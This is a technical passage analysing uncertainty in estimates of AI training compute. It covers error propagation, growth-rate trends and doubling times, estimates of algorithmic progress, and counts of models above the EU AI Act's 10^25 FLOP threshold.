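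Even independent errors don't cancel completely when they are large. Suppose two models are each estimated at 10²⁴ FLOP, but one estimate is three times too low and the other three times too high. The true values are 3 × 10²⁴ and 0.33 × 10²⁴, which add up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ instead of the estimated 2 × 10²⁴. Under Epoch AI's labels, an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. If errors in its Confident entries follow a lognormal distribution, the true total would average about 25% more than the sum of the estimates. For Likely entries, it would average 2.7 times the sum. The second figure may be too high, because the IPCC cautions that real data can have fewer extreme values than a lognormal distribution implies.

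### Changing c from 5 to 8

For a total made entirely with the parameter-token formula, c multiplies everything:

**Total = c × (sum of parameters × tokens)**

Changing c therefore changes the total by the same percentage whether the dataset has one model or 5,000. For an estimated total of 10²⁶ FLOP, the results are:

| c | Total (FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | −17% |
| 6 | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
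| 6.4 | 1.07 × 10²⁶ | +7% |
| 7 | 1.17 × 10²⁶ | +17% |
| 8 | 1.33 × 10²⁶ | +33% |

Many datasets mix methods. If 60% of the total comes from the parameter-token formula with c = 6 and the rest comes from developers' own logs, lowering c to 5 reduces the total by 10%, and raising it to 8 increases the total by 20%. Estimates from chip-hours can also change with c if they use a developer's published utilization.

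The full range of c overstates the uncertainty in most totals. A total depends on the average c of its models, with the largest models counting most, and c is usually between 6 and 7 for large dense models. If such models dominate a dataset, a total calculated with c = 6 is at most 14% too low.

### The carbon study's uncertainty analysis

In their main text, Wang and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for a sensitivity analysis with a wider range of c, but the appendix doesn't vary c. There, they assumed errors of 30% in the FLOP figure, 20% in a combined hardware term (chip efficiency, running time and cooling) and 10% in the carbon intensity of the grid. They made 1,000 random draws for each and calculated how much each contributed to the variance in emissions.

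| Source | Assumed error | Square, as share of the sum of squares | Published share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 30% | 64% | 66% |
| Hardware | 20% | 29% | 27% |
| Grid | 10% | 7% | 7% |

The published shares almost exactly match what the square-root rule gives for the assumed errors. The small differences probably come from the shape of the distribution. Lognormal draws with spreads of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 66%, 27% and 7%.

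This result does not depend on the models. Emissions are the product of the three terms, so a 30% change in FLOP changes every model's emissions by 30%, regardless of its size or how well it is documented. If the researchers had assumed a 20% change for FLOP and 30% for hardware, hardware would have been the main source of uncertainty in their analysis.

They conclude that FLOP estimates are the largest source of uncertainty, and that the uncertainty comes mainly from missing documentation rather than their method. Their analysis can't support either conclusion, because the first restates an assumption and the second was never tested.

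Another appendix of the same paper points to a different ranking. It lists typical errors for each input:

| Input | Typical error |
|---|---|
| FLOP, for models in Tiers 1 and 2 | 5–15% |
| FLOP, for models in Tier 3 | 60–80% |
| Power draw of the chips | 5–10% |
| Utilization | 10–25% |
| Extra running time from delays | 10–20% |
| Carbon intensity of the grid | 10–20% |

At the middle of each range, FLOP contributes 11% of the variance for models in Tiers 1 and 2, hardware 64% and the grid 25%. For Tier 3, where the researchers infer compute from the parameter count, FLOP contributes 86%. By the paper's figures, the first two tiers produce 93% of emissions, so FLOP would be the smallest source of uncertainty for most of the total. But the listed 5–15% for FLOP may be too low, since c alone can add 13%.

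#### The ranges for each tier

The paper's uncertainties of 40–70% for Tier 2 and 90–150% for Tier 3 don't seem to follow from the square-root rule and the listed errors, although the paper states that they do. For the low end of Tier 2, the rule gives √(5² + 5² + 10² + 10² + 10²), or 19%, rather than 40%.

| | Square-root rule | Plain sum | Stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | 19–42% | 40–90% | 40–70% |
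| Tier 3 | 63–89% | 95–155% | 90–150% |

The stated range for Tier 3 and the low end of the range for Tier 2 are close to the plain sum of the errors, so the researchers may have added the errors without squaring them.

The list of typical errors leaves out one term in the formula, the electricity a data centre uses for cooling and other overheads. The paper gives the ratio of total electricity to computing electricity as 1.2 to 1.7, or about 17% either side of the middle. Including this uncertainty would raise the Tier 2 range to 25–45%, still well below the stated range.

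The stated ranges may still be more realistic than those from the correct calculation. The list omits the error of assuming the wrong type of chip, even though the study's own regression implies that H100s emit 56% less than A100s for the same compute. The median error of 57% in the hidden-data test also suggests that 19–42% is too narrow for Tier 2.

Tier 1's stated uncertainty of 5–15%, by contrast, is too small for models whose emissions the researchers calculate from FLOP, because that calculation requires utilization, which has a listed uncertainty of 10–25%. That range is better suited to models with published emissions or electricity use.

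#### The ±40% for the total

To get the uncertainty of the total, Wang and colleagues took a middle value for each tier and averaged the three, weighted by each tier's share of emissions:

0.33 × 10% + 0.60 × 55% + 0.07 × 120% = 44.7%

The estimate of 60,000 tonnes plus or minus 24,000 uses an uncertainty rounded to about 40%. Without the rounding, it would be plus or minus 27,000 tonnes.

A weighted average is the right formula only if every error is shared, so that all the models are too high together or too low together. The IPCC suggests calculating extreme cases when the true amount of sharing is unknown. Using the paper's values for each tier, they are:

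| Assumption about the errors | Uncertainty of the total |
|---|---|
| Shared by all models | 45% |
| Shared within each tier, independent between tiers | 34% |
| Independent for every model, with equal sizes within each tier | Under 1% |

The last case is clearly unrealistic, because the researchers assume A100s whenever they can't identify a GPU, use the same allowance for cooling throughout and apply c = 6 to most language models. But assuming that all errors are shared is too pessimistic, because a misread token count for one model doesn't affect the others. The error in the total depends mostly on how much of the 55% for Tier 2 is shared, which the paper doesn't estimate.

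Correcting the tier ranges would matter about as much. Using the square-root rule and the middle of each listed range gives an uncertainty of 30% for Tier 2 and 76% for Tier 3. If Tier 1 stays at 10% and every error is treated as shared, the uncertainty in the total is 27%, or plus or minus 16,000 tonnes. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether their percentages are standard deviations or 95% ranges, which differ by about a factor of 2, so a reader can't tell whether the chance that the true total is outside the stated range is one in three or one in twenty.

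Ranges of this kind do not cover known biases. The IPCC tells inventory compilers to correct them before combining the remaining errors. The extra factor of 1.5 for mixture-of-experts models, for example, requires correcting the estimate, because widening the range would leave its centre in the wrong place.

#### What changing c would have shown

The missing analysis can be approximated from the paper's totals. Language models account for about 61% of the emissions. If those emissions rose in proportion to c, setting c to 5 would lower the study's total by 10%, to about 54,000 tonnes, and setting it to 8 would raise the total by 20%, to about 72,000 tonnes.

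The real effect is probably smaller. Emissions that come from published figures or chip-hours don't depend on c. For Tier 2, emissions scale with FLOP to the power of 0.829, so a 33% increase in FLOP raises emissions by 27%. Refitting the regression after changing c would offset much of the remaining increase through its constant term. The carbon total is therefore less sensitive to c than a FLOP total for the same models.

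### The 2024 study of training costs

Cottier and colleagues don't vary c either, but they tested several other constants. They estimated the cost of training 41 frontier models from the price of the chips, the share of the chips' value that training used up, and the electricity. They then changed some assumptions one at a time and recalculated the average cost:

| Change | Effect on average cost |
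|---|---|
| Chips lose 21% of their value a year instead of 28% | −15% |
| Chips lose 34% a year | +10% |
| Chips lose 50% a year | +30% |
| More time between buying the chips and training | −4% |
| Less time between buying the chips and training | +10% |
| Cloud rental prices instead of purchase prices | About +100% |

The rate at which chips lose value appears twice in the formula. A higher rate lowers the chips' value when training starts but increases the share of that value that training uses up. These effects partly cancel, so the cost changes less than the rate does. Changes in c are not offset in this way.

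Switching to cloud prices has by far the largest effect. It changes the method itself, so a study that varied only the constants would have missed it. Cottier and colleagues prefer purchase prices because frontier model developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements.

Their random sampling gives a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for a model trained on GPUs. They put GPT-4 at $40 million, so its range is $12 million to $160 million. The most important inputs were the price of the chips, accurate within a factor of 2, and the number of chip-hours, accurate within a factor of 3. Combining just those two errors on a log scale gives a factor of 3.7, close to the simulated range. The chip-hours error includes any error in c, because the researchers sometimes had to calculate chip-hours from training compute.

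Like Wang and colleagues' results, these depend on input ranges that are partly judgement, but Cottier and colleagues give evidence for at least some of their choices. They assumed that a complete server costs 1.3 to 2.1 times as much as its chips, after finding values of 1.54 to 1.69 for three Nvidia chips and about 1.4 in an industry estimate. They also give their results as multiples, which can't go below zero. Their ranges are for single models, and they don't calculate an error for a total or separate shared errors from independent ones.

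### What a sensitivity table should report

A useful table for a total lists each input's value, its plausible range, whether its error is shared, and how much the total changes when only that input changes. Each input's share of the total's variance, which the IPCC's inventory tables include for each category, shows where better information would help most.

The example below uses an invented dataset of 100 models with an estimated total of 10²⁶ FLOP, half of it from one model. It treats every value of c from 5 to 8 as equally likely and gives 90% ranges for the token counts.

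| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Kind of error | Effect on the total | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 6 | 5 to 8 | Shared | −17% to +33% | 71% |
| Largest model's tokens | 20 trillion | ±30% | Independent | ±15% | 28% |
| Other 99 models' tokens | Various | ±30% each | Independent | ±1.5% | Under 1% |
| All of the above | | | | −18% to +39% (90% range) | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | Left out | Included | Counting rule | +10% | – |

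The last row is separate because leaving out reinforcement learning is a choice about what to count. That choice has no probability, so the estimator should give a second total instead of widening the range. A published table would also need a source for each range so that readers can tell measured errors from guesses.

In this dataset, half of the total depends on the value of c for the largest model. Finding out how long that model's training texts were would therefore help much more than checking the token counts of the 99 smaller models, which would be almost useless.

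## Growth rates calculated from the estimates

A growth rate's reliability depends mostly on whether the errors in the estimates change over time and on which models are in the dataset.

### Fitting a trend line

Training compute has grown by a roughly steady factor each year, so it rises in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis. Researchers take the logarithm of each model's compute and find the line that best fits those values against the release dates:

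**log₁₀(compute) = a + b × date**

The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so compute doubles every 12 × 0.301 ÷ b months, or 3.61 ÷ b months.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | About 200,000× |
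| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | About 3,100× |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | About 1,000× |

Over five years, compute that doubles every 5.2 months grows about three times as much as compute that doubles every 6 months.

Researchers usually get a range for the slope by resampling the data, a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the dataset. Some models may appear more than once and others not at all. The computer then fits a new line to the sample and repeats the process, often 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the slopes is the 90% range.

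The range around an estimated growth rate is narrow when the dataset has many models over many years. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a range of 3.7× to 4.6×. For the last 27 months of that period, it found 4.4× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 11.8×. The estimate for OpenAI's five main GPT models was 10.9× a year, with a range of 4.0× to 62.6×.

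Resampling shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on which models happen to be in the dataset. It can't detect an error that affects all the newest entries, or show how the fitted trend would change if developers who withhold their compute figures published them.

### From 3.4 months to 5.2

The first well-known estimate of growth in training compute came from OpenAI in 2018. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* covered about 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. It found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012. That is about 18 doublings in 61 months, which gives nearly the same rate.

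In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2012. In its 2022 summary of the study, which has the same title, Epoch AI describes the dataset as roughly ten times the size of OpenAI's. About 90 of the systems date from AlexNet or later, so for the period that OpenAI studied and the years just after it, the dataset is closer to six times the size of OpenAI's.

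By 2024, Epoch AI had compute figures for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98. It calculated growth rates for several groups of these models and recommended 4–5× a year as a summary. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the most recent figure, 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
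| OpenAI, 2018 | About 15 with high compute | From 2012 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
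| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | From 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The estimates of about 4× in 2022 and 5× in 2026 describe different sets of models, so the rise between them is not evidence that growth sped up. For top language models since 2020, the estimate was already 5.0× in 2024. The main change since then is that the range has narrowed, from 3.1–7.3× to Epoch AI's more recent 4–6×.

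The 2026 figure may also be based on few models from 2026. *Trends in AI* reports that the trend for the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. An increase that large takes 5.7 years at 5× a year, so a trend line starting in January 2020 would end around September 2025.

### Why OpenAI's figure was so much higher

Ordinary estimation errors can't explain the gap between doubling times of 3.4 and 6 months. Over five years, the faster rate gives about 200 times as much growth. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 or 3, and where it published both an operation count and a hardware estimate for the same system, the two were within a factor of about 1.4 of each other.

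To investigate the difference, Sevilla and colleagues cut their dataset to roughly OpenAI's dates. Training compute for the 31 models from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, doubled every 3.7 months. Growth in orders of magnitude per year was 1.06 in OpenAI's study, 0.98 in the shortened dataset and 0.63 in the full dataset from 2012. By this measure, different models and estimates explain about a fifth of the gap between OpenAI's rate and the full dataset's, and the added years explain the rest.

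From AlphaZero to early 2022, compute doubled every 4.5 months, so both halves of the period had shorter doubling times than the 5.7 months for the whole. This is possible because the two trend lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth as much. Compute for leading models did not fall 20-fold in 2017. The early period ends with several huge game-playing systems, while the later one begins with many ordinary models, so much of the apparent effect of the dates covered comes from which models were included.

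Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the largest systems as a separate trend that began in 2015. Removing them changes the doubling time for OpenAI's period from 3.7 to 4.5 months, but the doubling time for the full period from 2012 is 5.7 months with or without them. The evidence for any of these explanations is weak because the 95% range for the 3.7-month figure, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes the later result.

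A change in what counts as training may matter even more. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. A later list of models by Epoch AI gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 230 times less. The newer figure probably leaves out the compute for the games the program played against itself, since Erben and colleagues estimated that choosing moves in those games took 99.8% of the total. With the lower figure, compute grew only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months instead of every 3.3. That calculation uses only two models, but it shows that one decision about what to count can produce nearly all the difference between the 2018 and 2022 results.

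### Errors that barely affect the slope

If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the trend line shifts but its slope doesn't change. For example, if every estimate is a third of the true value, the whole line is 0.48 orders of magnitude too low. Whether c is 6 or 6.4 therefore doesn't affect the growth rate, as long as the right value is the same for old and new models.

Independent errors make the slope less certain, but only slightly. For n models spread evenly over T years, errors with a standard deviation of u orders of magnitude give the slope a standard error of

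**3.46 × u ÷ (T × √n)**

The 3.46 is the square root of 12, which comes from the spread of evenly spaced dates. Epoch AI's "Confident" label, a factor of 3 with 90% probability, corresponds to a u of about 0.3. With 50 models over five years, the standard error is 0.029, and the 90% range extends 1.645 standard errors, or 0.048 orders of magnitude, on either side. That is a factor of 1.12, so if true growth were 5× a year, the 90% range for the estimate would be 4.5× to 5.6×.

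Real differences between models add much more uncertainty to growth rates than errors in the compute estimates do. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, frontier models were typically about 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 5) from the trend line, and all notable models about 1.8 (a factor of about 60). With 50 frontier models over five years and a growth rate of 5× per year, the frontier scatter alone gives a range of 3.9× to 6.5×. Adding independent estimation errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude widens the range only slightly, to 3.8× to 6.6×.

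Sevilla and colleagues allowed for estimation error by multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two in every round of resampling. This adds a standard deviation of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Their data already contained the original estimation errors, so the adjustment counts some of the error twice, but it widens the confidence interval by a negligible amount.

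### Errors that change over time

An error bends the trend when its typical size depends on the release date. Suppose the newest fraction p of the models all have an error of h orders of magnitude that the older ones don't. For evenly spaced dates, the slope changes by

**6 × p × (1 − p) × h ÷ T**

If the newest fifth of models over a five-year period are all three times too low, h is −0.48 and the slope falls by 0.09. True growth of 5× a year then looks like about 4×. The table compares this with other errors over the same five years:

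| Error | Measured growth when true growth is 5× |
|---|---|
| Every estimate three times too low | 5× |
| Independent errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude, 50 models | 4.5× to 5.6× (90% range) |
| Utilization rises 1.1× a year but estimators assume it is fixed | 4.5× |
| Newest fifth of models three times too low | 4.0× |
| Newest fifth of models two times too low | 4.4× |
| Newest half of models two times too high | 6.2× |

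The utilization figure comes from Epoch AI, which found an average rise of 1.1× a year among 22 frontier models, with a 90% range of 1.0× to 1.2×. If estimators assume constant utilization, they miss that part of the growth and measure 4.5× a year (5 ÷ 1.1) instead of 5×. Only hardware estimates have this error, so if half of the entries at every date used the parameter-token formula, measured growth would be about 4.8×. The utilization trend is uncertain, and recent mixture-of-experts models such as Beam had low utilization, so the bias could be zero or reversed.

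The case in the last row could arise if developers switched to 8-bit training halfway through the period and estimators multiplied the chips' 8-bit peak throughput by a utilization rate typical of 16-bit training.

Estimators can also cause drift by changing their assumptions. According to Epoch AI's summary of the 2022 study, the team often assumed 10% utilization, while Epoch AI recommends 30–40% in its guide from the same year. If a ten-year dataset used 10% for its older half and 30% for its newer half, although real utilization never changed, the newer estimates would be inflated threefold relative to the older ones, and true growth of 5× a year would look like 5.9×. Recalculating the old entries whenever an assumption changes would prevent this.

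The constant c probably changes over time too, because developers now train on longer texts. If the right value rose from 6 to 7.6 over five years and estimators kept using 6, they would measure growth of about 4.8× a year instead of 5×. This effect is smaller than the others because c can't change much for large models.

Leaving out reinforcement learning could be more serious. Few developers used much of it for language models before 2024, so omitting it hardly affects older entries. If it made up half of the compute for the newest fifth of models, the estimates for those models would be half their true values, and measured growth of 5× would mean true growth of about 5.7×. If reinforcement learning's share were only 10%, the true growth factor would be about 2% higher than the measured one.

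### Which models are in the dataset

Leaving out a model has little effect on the slope if the model would have been close to the line. But the missing models are likely to be recent and unusually large, because the biggest developers disclose the least, and leaving those out makes the slope too low. If their absence cuts the average size of recent models to a third, the effect is the same as underestimating recent models threefold, and growth of 5× again looks like 4×.

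Epoch AI tested whether missing compute figures affected its comparison of Chinese and other models, which used data from January 2025. The main results hardly changed when it added benchmark-based estimates for 11 models that had no compute figure, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is good evidence that those 11 gaps didn't matter, provided the added estimates were roughly right, but it doesn't show whether gaps among later models matter. For instance, eight models in Epoch AI's 2025 list of very large models had no compute figure, and a regression has to leave such models out.

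The recent trend can depend heavily on a single estimate, such as the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, growth of 5× a year would lead to a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. The earlier calculations for GPT-6 gave at most 1.6 × 10²⁷, which would suggest that growth has slowed. But Grok 4's chip-hours are also consistent with 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the same growth rate from there leads to 1.1 × 10²⁷, well within the range for GPT-6.

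#### Inclusion rules

Sevilla and colleagues used citations as one criterion for including a model, but chose systems from 2020 onward more subjectively because recent papers have had little time to be cited. A selection rule that adds small models mainly in recent years flattens the trend line, while one that adds them equally across all years lowers the line without changing its slope.

Averages for single years are especially sensitive to such rules. In *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), the median compute of notable models rises 47.8-fold from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. Growth over the two years averages about 8× a year. Developers are unlikely to have increased their compute so abruptly and then almost stopped. A change in the mix of models is more plausible, since a median can jump when a database adds fewer small academic models.

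A hand-picked sample has a similar weakness. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to 12 frontier models, from AlexNet to estimated runs of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, and finds that compute grew 3.5× a year, doubling every 6.6 months. The first and last values alone imply growth of nearly 5× a year, so the models chosen in between lower the result considerably, and choosing others could change it.

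The calculated growth rate also depends on the starting year. Notable language models have grown by 9.5× a year since 2017, almost as fast as OpenAI's 2018 figure. In 2017 they used much less compute than the largest game-playing systems, and they grew quickly until they caught up in about 2020. Growth for the largest language models then slowed to about 5× a year. A forecaster who extended the 9.5× trend would have overestimated later growth, because that rate includes a one-time catch-up.

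#### What "frontier" means

The calculated growth rate of training compute for frontier models depends on how "frontier" is defined. Sevilla and colleagues selected models whose training compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. Epoch AI has since replaced this definition with its top-ten rule. On the same data from 2010 to 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7× a year and the new one gives 5.3×.

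Part of the gap probably comes from the growth of the database. The old rule selects roughly the top fifth of models in any period. The newer rule selects the top ten, which were a large share of the few dozen systems on record in 2010 but a tiny share of the hundreds on record in 2024. The newer rule therefore becomes more selective over time, which makes the line steeper. The choice of ten makes little difference, since any cutoff from the top five to the top 20 gives a growth rate between 5.15× and 5.44×.

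A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, uses the narrowest definition and shows only the largest model to date. If that model's compute is overestimated, the chart hides any later growth until a model with a higher estimate appears. An overestimate has less effect under a top-ten rule because the other nine models also count.

The calculated growth rate also depends on how researchers treat outliers and whether they allow the rate to change partway through the period. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that frontier growth slowed to 4.2× a year after about 2018 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master excluded. Including them lowered the recent rate to 3.3×, because two very high points in 2017 make later growth look slower. In the comparison with China, reasonable choices about breakpoints and the number of top models gave rates between 4.2× and 4.8× a year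 for models from outside China.

These choices affect the growth rate about as much as the drifting errors in the table do. A range of 4–6× a year is reasonable for top language models since 2020, but it is based on one definition of the frontier and on the assumption that the missing models resemble the known ones.

### Checking growth against chips, time and speed

Training compute can grow because developers use more chips, use faster chips or train for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for 63 frontier models released since 2018, then compared them with the trend in the compute figures themselves:

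| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Product, for models with all three | 4.27× | 3.58–4.93× |
| Training compute | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The growth rates in the last two rows are close. Multiplying the first three growth rates gives only 3.65×, because some models lack some of the details, so each trend is fitted to a slightly different set of models. Epoch AI also took only the models with all three details, multiplied the details together for each model, and fitted a trend to the results, which gave 4.27×. The difference from the direct trend was well within the uncertainty.

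The agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because both come from the same database. When Epoch AI estimates a model's compute with the hardware formula, it multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilization. For those models, comparing compute with the product of the first three is partly circular. If a press report gives twice the true chip count, both figures double.

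The check is more informative for models whose compute figures came from the parameter-token formula or from the developer. Those figures don't depend on the recorded chips and hours, so agreement would suggest that both sets of records are sound. A useful version of the check would include only these models, though it would still miss compute absent from both records, such as a reinforcement learning stage that a developer never mentioned.

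The check also can't show whether utilization has risen. If utilization rose 1.1× a year and the compute figures were right, compute should grow 10% faster than the product of the other three factors. With compute growing at 4.17× a year, the product would grow at 3.79×, a difference of −0.38. The 90% range for the difference between the two trends is −0.4 to 0.7, which just includes −0.38.

The factors also vary between samples. For 38 language models that were in the top five at release, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4× a year after 2020, compared with 1.53× in the larger group since 2018. Starting the main analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6×.

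Chip sales are a more independent comparison because they don't depend on what developers disclose about their models. *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. If the largest runs grow 5× a year and last 1.5× longer each year, the computing power they use at any moment must grow about 3.3× a year, and the largest run's share of the world's new chips would rise by about a third each year. Developers could keep that up for several years, so the sales figures are consistent with the 5× trend. A return to OpenAI's 11.5× would contradict them, because the share would have to triple every year.

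### How the error affects estimates of algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually state it as a factor per year. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) puts it at 2–6× a year. Researchers infer the rate from performance, compute and release dates, so errors in the compute figures carry over into it.

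Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score C for each model. They assumed that the score rises with the natural logarithm of training compute F:

**C = k × ln(F) + b**

Here k is the gain from more compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with nearly the same methods at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

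Rearranging the formula shows how the growth in compute enters the result:

**Algorithmic progress = e^(yearly gain in C ÷ k) ÷ yearly growth in compute**

Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, which makes the numerator about 26. A result of 6× for algorithmic progress then implies that compute grew about 4.5× a year. If the data covered five years and the newest fifth of models had used twice their recorded compute, true compute growth would be about 5.1× a year. Algorithmic progress would fall from about 6× to 5×, because part of the improvement credited to better algorithms would have come from unrecorded compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for a similar reason, since compute figures for the final run leave out the compute used by the teacher model.

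A constant error in c cancels out, because it changes neither k nor the growth in compute. Uncertainty in k is a much bigger problem than an error of 10% or 20% in compute growth. The result is 5× a year using only the original Llama family, 4× using only Llama 2 and 20× using only Llama 3.1. With statistical uncertainty included, the results range from 1× to 50×.

The same error can have the opposite effect in another method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new designs and found that the advantage of the Transformer over the older LSTM design increases with compute. To turn this into a yearly rate, they used Epoch AI's figure for growth in compute, 4.1× a year. In one of their examples, the measured efficiency of successive Transformers relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year just because developers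 train them with more compute.

If that advantage follows a power law, compute growth of 5× a year would raise the 63% to 75%, and growth of 3.5× would lower it to 54%. Overestimating compute growth therefore makes algorithmic progress look faster by this method and slower by Ho and colleagues' method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1× a year. They compare this with 2.83× a year from a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho, that found a 22,000-fold gain. Over the same 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain is 2.5× a year, so part of the difference between the yearly rates comes from the number of years used.

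#### When random errors stop cancelling

The 2024 study fitted a formula that predicts a language model's error rate from its parameter count, training data and release year. Random errors in the estimates bias this fit because the estimates are among the formula's inputs. In a trend line for compute, random errors mostly cancel because the estimates are the values being predicted.

Errors in the compute estimates weaken the measured link between compute and performance. The regression then attributes too little of the improvement to growing compute and too much to the passage of time, which researchers interpret as algorithmic progress. Consider a simplified example with a single compute variable, in which true algorithmic progress is 3× a year, compute grows 5× a year, and the compute of models of the same age has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Independent errors of 0.3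 orders of magnitude would raise the estimate of progress to 4.9× a year. The same errors changed the compute trend by at most 12%. If the standard deviation among models of the same age were 1.8 orders of magnitude, the estimate would be 3.2× a year, because the errors would be small relative to the real differences.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a related bias that would remain even with perfect measurements. Developers choose how much data and compute to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they need less, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations with true progress of 45% a year, a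 correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and data gave an estimate of 16.5% a year, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. He warns that the exact size of the bias depends on his assumptions.

Random errors in recorded dataset size have the same effect as a negative correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality. When a record overstates how much data a developer used, the model performs worse than expected for a dataset of the recorded size, as it would if the developer had used that much data with poor algorithms.

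Whitfill also compared the strength of the link between data and performance in the 2024 study with its strength in controlled experiments. The study's value was about 0.04 and the experimental value about 0.37, which suggests, as a first approximation, that the study overstated the logarithmic rate of progress ninefold. Errors in the recorded data are unlikely to explain so large a gap, because they would have to be nearly three times as large as the real differences between models of the same age. Experiments avoid both problems because the researchers set the amount of compute and data themselves, but they can do so only at a small scale. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate their results to 2023 compute levels.

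## Counting models above a legal threshold

If every compute estimate is 20% too high, the estimated growth rate is still correct, but some models are wrongly counted as above a fixed threshold. The most consequential threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models at or above that threshold gives compute figures for 25 of its 33 entries, and six of those figures are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all 25 figures were 20% too high, the actual compute of those six models would be at or below the threshold, and the count would fall from 25 to 19.

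Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because thresholds are orders of magnitude apart. They write that doubling an estimate would only turn a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into one of 4 × 10²⁵. Both figures are above the threshold, so the example doesn't cover errors that move a model across it. Fourteen of the 25 figures in Epoch AI's list are no more than three times the threshold. Even Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows an error of a factor of 3, which could mean that the true figure for any of these models is at or below the threshold.

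### The thresholds in law

The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to decide which models are general-purpose. A model trained with more than that normally qualifies if it can generate text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative, and the Commission would exclude a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP if all it could do well was transcribe speech. The 10²⁵ threshold isn't conclusive either, because a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

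The EU's rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

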